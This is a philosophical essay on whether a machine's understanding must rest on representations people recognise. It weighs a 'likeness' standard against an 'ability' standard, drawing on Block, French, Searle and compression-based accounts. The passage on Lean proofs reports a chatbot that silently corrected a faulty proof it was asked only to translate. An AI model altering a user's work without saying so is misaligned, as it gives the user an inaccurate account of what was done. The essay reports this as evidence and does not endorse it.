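# Judging machine understanding: whether a system's representations must be ones people recognise

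## What is in question when people ask whether a machine understands

The question of machine understanding is whether an artificial system grasps its subject or only gives right answers about it. Philosophers asked this long before any machine could hold a conversation. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a system that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. The question became practical with large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word and now write software and mathematical proofs. Researchers can study the internal workings of these programs, and some of what they find corresponds to nothing in human thought.

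Suppose a system produces correct mathematics, but the people who examine its workings find no concept or method that any mathematician uses. One observer concludes that the system does not understand mathematics, while another concludes that it understands mathematics in its own way. They may agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it understands, because they judge by different standards.

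### The October 2026 mathematics release

Half of that case is close to real. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Several contain claimed answers to famous open questions. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

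Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that fourteen more were revised within days, and that a proof-checking program from Liu's group found mistakes in eleven manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would also help in judging the model's understanding, because successes alone don't show where a system's understanding ends. As of late November 2026, much of the release is probably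 correct, but outsiders are far from having checked all of it.

A Lean check establishes that a formal proof supports a formal statement, but not that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound, or even that it is the same argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, in which the multiplicities of the two roots were swapped. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot fixed the error without saying so and returned a correct proof. They also examined a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI had announced in September. They found that one estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version needs five because the code sums a different series. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach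 to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks that the Lean code proves a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The other half of the imagined case, the alien method, has much less support. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Xie examined 38 of the 372 families with the help of AI and repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings. For instance, an argument about a property of infinite groups uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points. Some devices looked new to Xie, who did not certify the proofs and calls the judgements of novelty provisional. Many readers find the papers hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his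 favourite problems. This difficulty does not show that the methods are alien, because a badly written proof can use ordinary mathematics. All of this evidence also concerns only the text the model produced. Finding out what happened inside the model would require examining its internal activity, which outsiders cannot do while OpenAI keeps the model to itself.

### What there is to find inside a network

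A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which may, for example, suppress anything below a threshold. The weights start out random, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will track. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

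A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its internal activity changes with every input. This activity is the set of numbers that the neurons put out while the network processes one particular picture or sentence. A layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which can be treated as a point h in a space with n axes. If v is a vector of length one in that space, the product v·h gives how far the point lies in the direction of v. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use furriness as an example. If texts about cats lie far along some direction and texts about bridges do not, that direction can reasonably be called a furriness dimension. A dimension here means any direction along which a network distinguishes its inputs, which researchers also call a feature.

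The idea that networks store features as directions is a hypothesis, though a good deal of evidence supports it. These directions need not line up with single neurons. A layer can hold many more features than it has neurons if their directions are nearly at right angles to one another, although activity along one direction then spills slightly into others. Researchers call this superposition. Under superposition, one neuron can take part in dozens or hundreds of features, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little.

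To learn whether a network's activity carries a particular piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to predict that information from the activity. They might feed the network thousands of place names, record the activity for each, and fit a probe to predict latitude. If the probe also works on names it was not fitted on, the activity contains latitude in readable form. Beckmann and Queloz mention work of this kind that found latitude and longitude in Llama-2, a language model from Meta. But a probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for, and its success does not show that the network uses the information.

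A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses when it acts on that thing. A state that carries information but is not used in this way is only a trace. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) gives two conditions that part of a model must meet to represent a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's output.

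Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested both conditions in 2024 on a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, in work that Beckmann and Queloz describe. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and reached its strongest activity only when the input involved the bridge. That meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers intervened, deliberately changing the model's internal state to see how its behaviour would change. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

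### Performance, stored facts and consciousness

A system can perform correctly without understanding. The standard illustration is Block's memorised table, a lookup table of ready-made answers that gives the right output every time without using a general method. Real systems are rarely pure lookup tables. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, described an intermediate case in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* in July 2025. He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and 99% of its routes were accurate. But when they tried to assemble a map from the model's output, it contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park. Anyone who scored only the routes would have credited the model with knowledge of the city it did not have.

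Stored knowledge is closer to understanding, but still distinct from it. A child who has memorised every sum up to ten plus ten knows a hundred or so facts. Freiesleben would say that she has learned addition if she can also solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen. He notes that this comes in degrees, since she may manage positive numbers but fail with negative ones. Many philosophers hold that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together, as well as knowing the parts. Neural networks can go through something like this shift from stored knowledge to understanding. In what researchers call grokking, a network appears only to memorise its examples for a long stretch of training, then quite suddenly starts to get unseen cases right, usually while its internal workings become simpler. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network has replaced a collection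 of cases with something more general.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it feels like to be that system, is also a separate question. One can ask whether a program grasps addition without settling whether it is conscious. Answers to new problems and interventions on internal states bear directly on the grasp of addition, but only doubtfully, if at all, on feeling. Not everyone will accept this separation. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen points out in the Harvard Gazette that we assume a person who says it is raining has felt rain on the skin. Someone who considers that feeling part of understanding rain will not be persuaded by any test of what a system can do.

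### Three ways for a representation to be recognisable

People who say that a machine's representations are, or are not, human-recognisable can mean different things. They may mean that a person can name what a dimension tracks. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively, so the set of human concepts can grow, as it did with the concept of a smartphone, which nobody had a hundred years ago. They may also mean that the system judges similarity as people do, and so groups and separates items in the same way. Or they may mean that the system follows steps that people follow to reach an answer.

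The example of judging a melon shows how these can differ. A shopper presses the end of the melon, sniffs it, and combines the two impressions. Three hypothetical machines also judge melons.

- One shines a light through the fruit and measures sugar. Anyone can name what it tracks. Yet it puts a collapsing, overripe melon next to a perfect one because their sugar is equal, as no shopper would, and it neither presses nor sniffs.
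- Another combines forty light readings into a score for which there is no word. Its groups match the shoppers' groups almost exactly, although nobody can say what the score measures and the procedure is nothing like theirs.
- The last has a mechanical thumb and an artificial nose, and it presses, sniffs and combines, in that order. But the nose reacts to vapours that people cannot smell. The quantity it computes has no name, and its groups look odd to any shopper.

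Each machine is recognisable in one sense and strange in the other two, and all of them might pick good melons most of the time.

Xie's report of established methods in new settings is evidence that the written proofs in the mathematics release contain nameable ideas and familiar steps. It does not show which problems the model represents internally in similar ways, or whether the written steps are the ones that produced the result. There is evidence that some dimensions in other networks fail the naming test. Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues indicating that image classifiers pick up texture patterns that predict the right label but that people do not use. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

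### The likeness standard and the ability standard

Under the likeness standard, a system understands only if its representations or methods resemble those of people. A system that reaches the right answer by methods unlike ours performs well but does not understand. Few writers state the standard this strongly. Chen comes close when she says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not", although she asks for a human relation to the world more than for human-like internal states. The philosopher Florian Boge comes closer on the content of representations. According to Freiesleben, Boge holds that networks develop proxies that can stand in for a concept in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Critics object that the likeness standard assumes the answer to the question it is meant to settle.

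Under the ability standard, a system understands to the degree that its representation supports certain abilities, whatever form the representation takes. Vafa uses a criterion of this kind when he asks whether a model reliably shows a world model, an internal model of how a domain works that lets it generalise and reason in unfamiliar conditions. The standard belongs to a wider family of philosophical accounts that treat understanding as an ability.

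Freiesleben finds that many in the machine-learning community believe a network that does a human task must have developed the human concepts for it. If that were true, the two standards would always lead to the same verdict, so people who believe it have had little reason to choose between them. But Freiesleben also finds that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. This matters because the verdicts can differ only if capable systems can run on non-human ones.

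Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the debate over understanding in language models in PNAS in 2023. Beckmann and Queloz quote their remark that concepts are "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". The remark is about people, and the two standards differ on how much of it must also apply to a machine. Beckmann and Queloz set out to answer the sceptical, deflationary view that a language model continues a text by exploiting surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which, and has no grasp of what the words are about.

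They reply that a single model contains a range of mechanisms. At the lowest level are memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb. Above these they distinguish features that unify the many appearances of one thing, links between features that amount to facts about the world, and compact mechanisms that replace many separate facts with a principle. All of these operate together, in a mixture they regard as unlike human thought, and they prefer to ask which mechanism does a given job rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

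Vafa said in 2025 that the field had "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. He judged that the language models of that time had deficient world models, while Beckmann and Queloz hold that such models can already have the kind of internal organisation that understanding needs. They disagree about how coherent and general a system's representations have to be, and about what the experiments show on this, but neither side requires the machine to think as people do.

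## Checking whether the likeness standard is circular

Someone who applies the likeness standard to a machine is making a short argument, usually without writing it out:

1. To understand a subject is to represent it as people do.
2. This machine does not represent the subject as people do.
3. So this machine does not understand the subject.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Researchers can investigate the second premise by looking inside the machine, and it probably holds for some machines. The dispute is over the first premise, which nobody can assess as stated because any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both carry digits when they add, but only the child needs food. Anyone who relies on the first premise has to say in which respects a machine must resemble people.

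### In which respects must a machine resemble people?

If the standard requires likeness in every respect, it rules out every machine before anyone has examined it, since a difference in material is enough. It also rules out most people, as adults adding 48 and 37 show. One adds the tens, then the units, and gets 70 + 15. Another moves 2 from the 37 to the 48 and gets 50 + 35. Someone who trained on an abacus may picture the beads and read off the result. They all reach 85, and nobody would say that only one of them understands addition. The standard could instead require likeness only in the respects that all people share, but those include having a heartbeat and having been born, which have nothing to do with addition.

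This version of the standard is only a stipulation. Anyone may reserve the word "understand" for human beings, just as a by-law may define "vehicle" to exclude bicycles. But the conclusion that a machine doesn't understand then reflects only how the speaker uses the word, and we have learned nothing about the machine.

A more sensible answer is that the machine must resemble people in the respects that make for understanding. I suspect most people who are drawn to the likeness standard have this answer in mind, but the answer is circular.

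Under the likeness standard, a machine understands if it "resembles people in whatever makes for understanding". To apply the standard, one must already know what makes for understanding, which is what the standard was supposed to define. The philosopher David Armstrong ran into the same problem in 1968, when he defined mental states by the behaviour they tend to bring about. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, quotes his warning that this definition works if "behaviour" means bodily movement, but presupposes what it is meant to explain if "behaviour" already implies a mind. The likeness standard fails in the second way. It also can't settle a disagreement, because two observers who disagree about a machine will also disagree about what makes for understanding.

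The respects can also be named one by one, in terms of what they let a system do. A system that understands addition might have to solve longer sums than any it learned from, notice when an answer is impossible, and work back from a total to a missing number. This version is not circular, but a machine that does these things would meet the condition even if no human being had ever added anything. People may have given us the idea for the list, but meeting it doesn't depend on being like them, so this version is the same as the ability standard.

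The remaining respects are specific to people but are not abilities, such as following the human steps for addition or having living nerve cells. The defender must explain why a system that lacks such a feature, but does everything else, fails to understand. If the reason is that the feature makes some further ability possible, we can test for that ability directly. If there is no reason, the argument begs the question, because the opponent holds that a system might understand without the feature. Begging the question differs from circularity, which is a fault in a definition rather than an argument. A stipulation can therefore be harmless as an announcement about how a word will be used, yet beg the question when used as a premise against someone who rejects it.

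### A test of flight that only seagulls pass

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, tells a parable about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do. Nor can they define it by wings and feathers, because penguins have both and can't fly. They give up and devise a test instead. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and they certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which.

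They accept that any machine passing the test certainly flies, but they draw no conclusion about one that fails. This caution matters because helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fly and would all fail the test. Passing is a sufficient condition for flight but not a necessary one, and the first premise of the likeness argument doesn't distinguish between the two. Representing addition as people do may well be enough for understanding it, but it doesn't follow that understanding addition requires doing so.

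French aimed the parable at the test that Alan Turing had proposed forty years earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed asking how well a machine could take the place of one of them. French accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objects that an interrogator can always find questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life. For example, the interrogator could ask how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. People from the same culture give similar ratings because the sounds unconsciously bring up similar associations, such as "ugly" and "snugly".

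French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would be different for it, so its associations would differ from ours, and a patient interrogator could detect this. Yet nobody thinks that intelligence depends on where the eyes are. French concludes that intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations below conscious thought, but not necessarily a human one. French (2000) later described the test as too hard for any machine that was not a "carbon copy of ourselves".

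His practical prediction that only something with human experience could pass now looks less secure, because he made it before there were language models, which absorb many human associations from text without living a human life. The logical point still holds, since learning to rate teddy-bear names as we do would show that a machine is like us, and one that never learned to do so might still be intelligent.

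Turing had raised the problem himself. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. He then asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. That reply works if we only draw conclusions from success, but it doesn't help us judge a machine that thinks differently and fails. Oddly, a machine that adds perfectly might also have to hide this ability to play well. In one of Turing's own sample answers, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gets a total that is wrong by a hundred.

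### Chauvinism, liberalism and inflated standards

Block gave the two possible errors their usual names. He calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental properties to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants them to systems that don't. His example of chauvinism is the theory that pain is a brain state, which would exclude any creature that had a mind but no brain. To illustrate liberalism, he imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of little men inside its head, each following one simple rule, who together reproduce a person's responses. He thinks a theory is too liberal if it implies that this system feels pain.

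Block then considers a theory that looks like the likeness standard. It identifies mental states with the states that a scientific psychology of human beings would describe. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and argue in their philosophy journals. Psychologists from both planets then find that the two species' underlying mental processes are very different. One species might store much more and compute much less than the other, or reason from more axioms with fewer rules. Block thinks that in many versions of this story the Martians would clearly still think and enjoy things, and that denying it would be "crude human chauvinism".

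Block also distinguishes recognising a mind from having one. Likeness to us may be a condition for recognising a mind, but that gives no reason to make it a condition for having one. He does say that if our only reason to credit a system with a mind is that somebody built it to behave as we do, then differences in its inner workings are a reason for doubt. This seems right for machines too. Unfamiliar workings can justify examining a system more closely, but they don't settle the result.

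A related mistake is to set the bar above what people usually do. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, found this mistake in a long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Both sides agreed that chimpanzees sometimes responded to what others could see when competing with them, but mostly failed to when cooperating. Defenders counted the success as a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli required an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Because the two sides defined theory of mind differently, more experiments didn't lead them to agree.

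Povinelli also conceded that people themselves don't use the demanding ability in most everyday dealings with each other. Buckner calls this error anthropofabulation, which means defining a psychological term by human performance while exaggerating what that performance is like. He adds that the sceptics' criticism of the experiments works only if one already accepts their definition, so it can't count as evidence for that definition. A critic might make the same mistake about arithmetic by denying that a machine understands addition because it can't explain why carrying works, though many adults who add correctly couldn't explain it either.

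In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a bias about method instead of level. They call it mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a machine's solution isn't general, even when the machine performs as well as people or better. If a language model learns a general procedure for addition that differs somewhat from the one people use, they say, the difference alone doesn't show that the model lacks competence. A lookup table of sums lacks competence because it can't handle new sums, and a person who had memorised the table would lack it for the same reason.

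A mechanistic chauvinist could reply that we know the human method is general but can't be sure that an unfamiliar one is. That is a fair reason to test the unfamiliar method on new sums, but not to ignore the result if it passes.

### Could "understanding" work like "gold"?

A more careful defender can avoid the circle by borrowing an idea that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. People used the word "gold" long before they knew what gold was. They pointed to samples, and the word applied to whatever shared the samples' underlying nature, which turned out to be atomic number 79. Iron pyrites looks similar but has a different nature, so it was never gold. Perhaps "understanding" works the same way, with human cases as the samples. A machine would then understand only if it shared their underlying nature, however well it performed.

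This answers the charge of circularity, because the samples come from ordinary use and nobody needs a prior definition of understanding to point at them. But it doesn't establish the first premise, because it leaves open what the hidden nature is. People who understand addition share nerve cells and much else, but they may also share a more general way of organising information that a machine could have in another form. If all our samples of gold were wedding rings, we shouldn't conclude that gold is ring-shaped. Chemists settled on atomic number because it explains how gold behaves, including its weight and its resistance to most acids. By the same reasoning, the hidden nature of understanding should be whatever explains what people who understand can do. Someone would have to discover that only human-like representations can explain those abilities.

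There may also be no single nature to find. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and we still call both jade. Block considers a "universal" psychology that would cover every creature with a mind. Like other sciences, it would start with a rough list of cases and look for kinds that support general laws about most of them. He expects that the result would depend partly on which creatures we happened to meet first and would leave many possible organisms undecided. Buckner adds a doubt about the comparison with natural kinds. If a disputed psychological term names a natural kind, its blurred edges may only reflect our ignorance, but if its definition has to include an evaluative word such as "reliable", the blur may be permanent. "Understanding" looks more like the second sort of term, since we routinely ask whether someone understands a thing *well enough*.

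### Thought that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson's essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) offers another route to something like the likeness standard. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable into our own, because we can't grasp what truth in a language is apart from translating it. If nobody could interpret anything a creature did as saying something, we would have no grounds for calling its activity speech. A defender of the likeness standard might extend this to machines and argue that if we can't translate a machine's representations into our concepts, we have no grounds for calling what it does thought.

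Davidson said that simply making translatability the criterion of a language would be a decree, and that the claim should be the conclusion of an argument. His own argument, if it works, provides that support. The main question is whether Block's distinction between recognising a mind and having one still makes sense when recognition would be impossible in principle, as Block's view allows and Davidson's denies.

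However, we don't need to settle this to judge the machines in dispute. Davidson was writing about total failure of translation, and a language model that answers questions in English is far from that case. He was also concerned with interpreting speech and action rather than internal activity. We don't doubt that a friend has thoughts just because we don't translate the activity of their nerve cells. Block's Martians publish novels that we can read, although their inner workings are unlike ours. An unfamiliar dimension inside a network might be the same kind of difference.

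Even the claim that such a dimension is untranslatable is hard to defend. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, imagines overhearing angels who use the word "flurg". We can introduce a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if it refers to anything. The philosopher Matti Eklund objects that our word would still not present the thing the way theirs does. Richardson answers that we can also create new vocabulary that copies the structure of the alien expressions, part for part, so that our terms combine as theirs do. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can.

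On Richardson's account, we may lack direct understanding, in which hearing a sentence is enough for us to have the thought it expresses. We could still know *that* a sentence means such-and-such, as someone with a phrasebook might. Richardson is writing about languages, so applying this to networks is an extension, but it fits well. Researchers could name a dimension and learn when it becomes active and how it combines with others, without ever thinking in its terms. That would be a limit on the researchers' minds and wouldn't show that the machine understands nothing.

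### Does understanding need consciousness or meaning?

The best-known argument that machines lack understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle inferred that running a program can't by itself make a computer understand, because the computer also only manipulates symbols by rules. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still understand nothing.

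Whoever wins that exchange, the argument gives little support to the likeness standard. Searle thought that running a program was never enough for understanding, so even a machine that followed human steps exactly, with human-like representations at every stage, would fail. He required the brain's causal powers, or powers equal to them. If those are defined as the powers that produce understanding, we are back with the circular version. The requirement would be informative if someone could identify the powers independently, but Searle left that to future biology.

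Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, goes further towards a testable claim, but part of the case rests on definitions. Pepperell uses "natural understanding" for the human kind and "machine understanding" for the same human-like capacity in a mechanical system. Current programs have "artificial understanding", which Pepperell grants may not require consciousness, at least in some cases. The list of properties of natural understanding comes from two human examples, solving a word puzzle and learning to see the objects in a cubist painting by Picasso. It includes consciousness, sudden insight and a feeling of reward. Given those definitions, a machine without experience can't have machine understanding, and no experiment is needed to show it. The list is also too demanding as a set of conditions, since Pepperell notes that people sometimes reach understanding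 by working through a problem logically, without sudden insight.

Separately from any definition, Pepperell hypothesises that people cope with hard and unfamiliar cases partly *because* they consciously experience the drive for insight, the bringing together of different ideas, and the reward of success. If true, this would explain why machines without consciousness generalise poorly. It would also provide a reason to think that a human feature matters, which the likeness standard badly needs.

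The evidence for the hypothesis is thin so far. Pepperell cites work in which image classifiers often beat people at recognising objects from parts of easy pictures but did worse on ambiguous ones. Those systems date from 2019 or earlier, so the gap may not hold for later machines. A gap in performance also has many possible causes besides a lack of consciousness. Pepperell says the proposal needs further analysis and ideally empirical testing. If a machine with no sign of consciousness handled hard cases as well as people do, the hypothesis would be much weaker. The hypothesis is meant to explain robust performance, so it already relies on what a system can do.

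The linguist Emily Bender bases her doubts on meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, which they took to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

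The bear example is a prediction about ability, so we can check predictions like it. If a system trained on text gives useful help in situations that are new to it, that counts against the prediction but doesn't affect the definition of meaning. The definition requires a connection with speakers and the world, not human-like internal states. Such states might not be enough anyway. Block mentions an argument from Putnam and Kripke that believing water is wet requires some causal contact with water, so your exact double on a planet with a different liquid would lack the belief. A machine might have the right connections and very unfamiliar representations, or the reverse. Searle and Bender may both be right that a given machine lacks something, but the missing thing isn't a likeness between its representations and ours in either case.

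### People as the only sure example

A more modest case for judging language models against people is that humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language, and the models learn from what humans have written. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the investigation has to begin with such comparisons, but they object to letting the starting point set the conditions for success. They treat human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which researchers use to decide what to look for first. What the researchers find may then lead them to change the description of the ability, and in time they may need new categories for machines.

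They also warn against including physical implementation in a definition. If understanding addition partly means doing it with nerve cells, then a silicon computer that understands addition is logically impossible, like a married bachelor, and studying the computer would be pointless. To keep the question open to evidence, they recommend describing abilities by the algorithms, or procedures, a system follows, and leaving aside what it is made of.

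This argument proves less than it may seem to. The likeness standard in its usual form is already about representations and methods, which a silicon computer could in principle share with us. Whether a given computer does is an open empirical question, so the standard doesn't exclude machines by logic alone. But it gives no reason why sharing our methods should be necessary. On that point, the stronger part of Millière and Rathkopf's answer is their distinction between a guide for the search and a condition on the result. An islander who has only seen seagulls should certainly begin by studying them, but that doesn't make likeness to seagulls a condition on the result.

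### Is the ability standard a stipulation too?

Defenders of the likeness standard can make the same charge against the ability standard by asking who decided that understanding consists of abilities. No experiment can show that the word "understanding" refers to what a system can do and not to a feeling of things falling into place. Someone who uses the word for the feeling isn't making a factual mistake, so the ability standard does contain a stipulation to the extent that it sets that use aside.

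A list of abilities can become circular as well. If it includes "explains the subject with real insight", Armstrong's warning applies, and we need to know what understanding is before we can use the list. The abilities have to be described without relying on the idea of understanding, such as solving sums with more digits than any in training. The list may also favour people unintentionally. French's own suggestions for judging intelligence are sorting things into categories, learning new concepts, adapting old ones and making analogies, all of which we know about from our own case. The AI researcher François Chollet openly uses the range of human tasks as his standard.

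So the two standards differ in how well people can defend the choices they involve. Buckner proposes a way to compare rival definitions of a disputed psychological term. First, a definition has to fit the cases everyone agrees on, so a definition of "bald" can't include someone with a full head of hair. We then weigh the scope of the remaining definitions, meaning how many cases each covers, against their power, meaning how much we can learn about a case from knowing that it meets the definition. A definition of understanding as human-like representation has a narrow scope but could have great power, since everything psychologists know about people would apply to whatever met it. A definition by abilities covers more systems and lets us predict which new problems they will solve. But if those systems had only the listed abilities in common, we would learn little else about them from knowing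 that they met the definition.

Descartes used something close to the ability standard against machines in the seventeenth century, so it did not originate as a way to favour them. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicted that machines might match or beat us at some things but would inevitably fail at others, which would reveal that they were acting "not from understanding". He reasoned that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of situation, whereas reason works in all of them. We can tell that he was wrong about how much one machine could do because his test depended on performance. A sceptic who required human-like parts would never have had to revise the verdict, however many things a machine without them could do.

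Block's worry about liberalism remains. In his most extravagant case, a rich sheikh takes over the economy of a small country and arranges its flows of money so that they relate to one another as the states of a person's mind do. Many people will feel that it would be wrong to say this economy understood addition, even if it had all the right abilities, though the feeling may be about consciousness. Block himself doubts that a system run by little men could produce pain more than he doubts that it could produce memory. He thinks there is good reason to credit such a system with remembering things if it works as human psychology says we do. That concession covers only systems whose psychology matches ours, so it doesn't prove the general case.

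Buckner also insists on even treatment, following David Hume's remark that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. He admits that this too could beg the question if it assumed from the start that animals share the ability in dispute, so he limits it to cases where they might plausibly share it. For the ability standard, this means that people have to face the same list as machines. If most adults who can add would fail an item, either that item doesn't belong on the list or fewer people understand addition than we thought.

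## Stating a standard by what a representation lets a system do

If likeness to people is the wrong standard, we can judge a system by what it can do, but the standard has to require more than right answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) shows why with an imagined machine that holds a typed conversation under a time limit. The two sides can type only so many different things before time runs out, so a team of programmers could in principle write out every sensible conversation in advance and store them all in a lookup table. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass the test, yet Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table.

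Block's argument depends only on his lookup-table machine being conceivable, although nobody could build it. A twenty-word question drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, the remaining 10³⁶ would be far more than all the world's computers could store. If the machine is conceivable, no list of outputs can define understanding, because someone could have written any output on the list into the table beforehand, including explanations and answers to what-if questions. The ability standard therefore has to cover how a system produces its answers, which is why a system meets it only when a representation supports the abilities.

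The table would also have to be very large. Real systems have limited storage, so a tester can rule out reliance on a table alone if a system answers enough varied new questions.

### What a table costs and what a rule costs

Addition modulo 113 shows how much shorter a rule can be than a table of answers. You add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 126, which becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer is one of 113 values and takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a full table needs roughly 87,000 bits. In a common programming language, the rule is (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each.

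The gap widens as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 1,009, the table needs about 10 million bits and the rule needs one more character. The nine-character rule relies on a language with addition and remainders built in, and a fair count would include the length of their definitions. But that length stays nearly constant, while the table grows with the number of cases.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this contrast to define memorising. He borrows an inequality from the theory of minimum description length:

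L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here D is the data, H is a hypothesis about the data, and L is the length of the shortest description in bits. Stating a rule and then listing whatever it gets wrong must take fewer bits than listing the data outright. Suppose a printed table of sums modulo 113 contains a hundred misprints. Recording each one takes 13.6 bits for its position and 6.8 bits for the value printed there, so all hundred take about 2,000 bits. The rule plus the misprints is still far shorter than the table. If the answers were random, no rule would give a shorter description than listing them.

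There are partial successes between the table and the rule. A clerk who notices that a + b equals b + a needs only 6,441 entries, or about 44,000 bits. This satisfies the inequality, although the clerk still can't add. Now suppose the clerk has seen a random 60% of the pairs, the share that Freeborn used to train a network on this task. A plain table of those pairs doesn't help with the other 40%, where a guess is right once in 113 tries. The clerk gets about 60% of them right, because each missing pair has a 60% chance that its mirror image is among the pairs already seen. The clerk has grasped one fact about addition, and it helps with new pairs only as far as that fact applies, which fits Freeborn's view that understanding comes in degrees.

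He adds that compression is necessary but not sufficient, since a shortcut that works only in the training data can compress that data very well. The regularity also has to hold in fresh data from the same source.

The inequality is hard to apply to a neural network because researchers can only estimate the relevant length. From the dimensions Freeborn gives, his network for modular addition has roughly 400,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits each, they take up about 150 times as much space as the full table, so by a literal count the network has compressed nothing. The relevant length is how short a description of the weights could get if someone simplified them as far as possible without changing the answers, which Freeborn calls the effective description length.

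Freeborn also proposes a behavioural test, which changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answer stays the same. For example, adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves their sum unchanged. A network that has memorised part of the addition table will often fail this test, but one that has stored the whole table will pass. This doesn't contradict Freeborn, who treats the test only as a necessary condition. But when a subject is small enough to store whole, a tester also has to look inside the system.

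### What five accounts ask for

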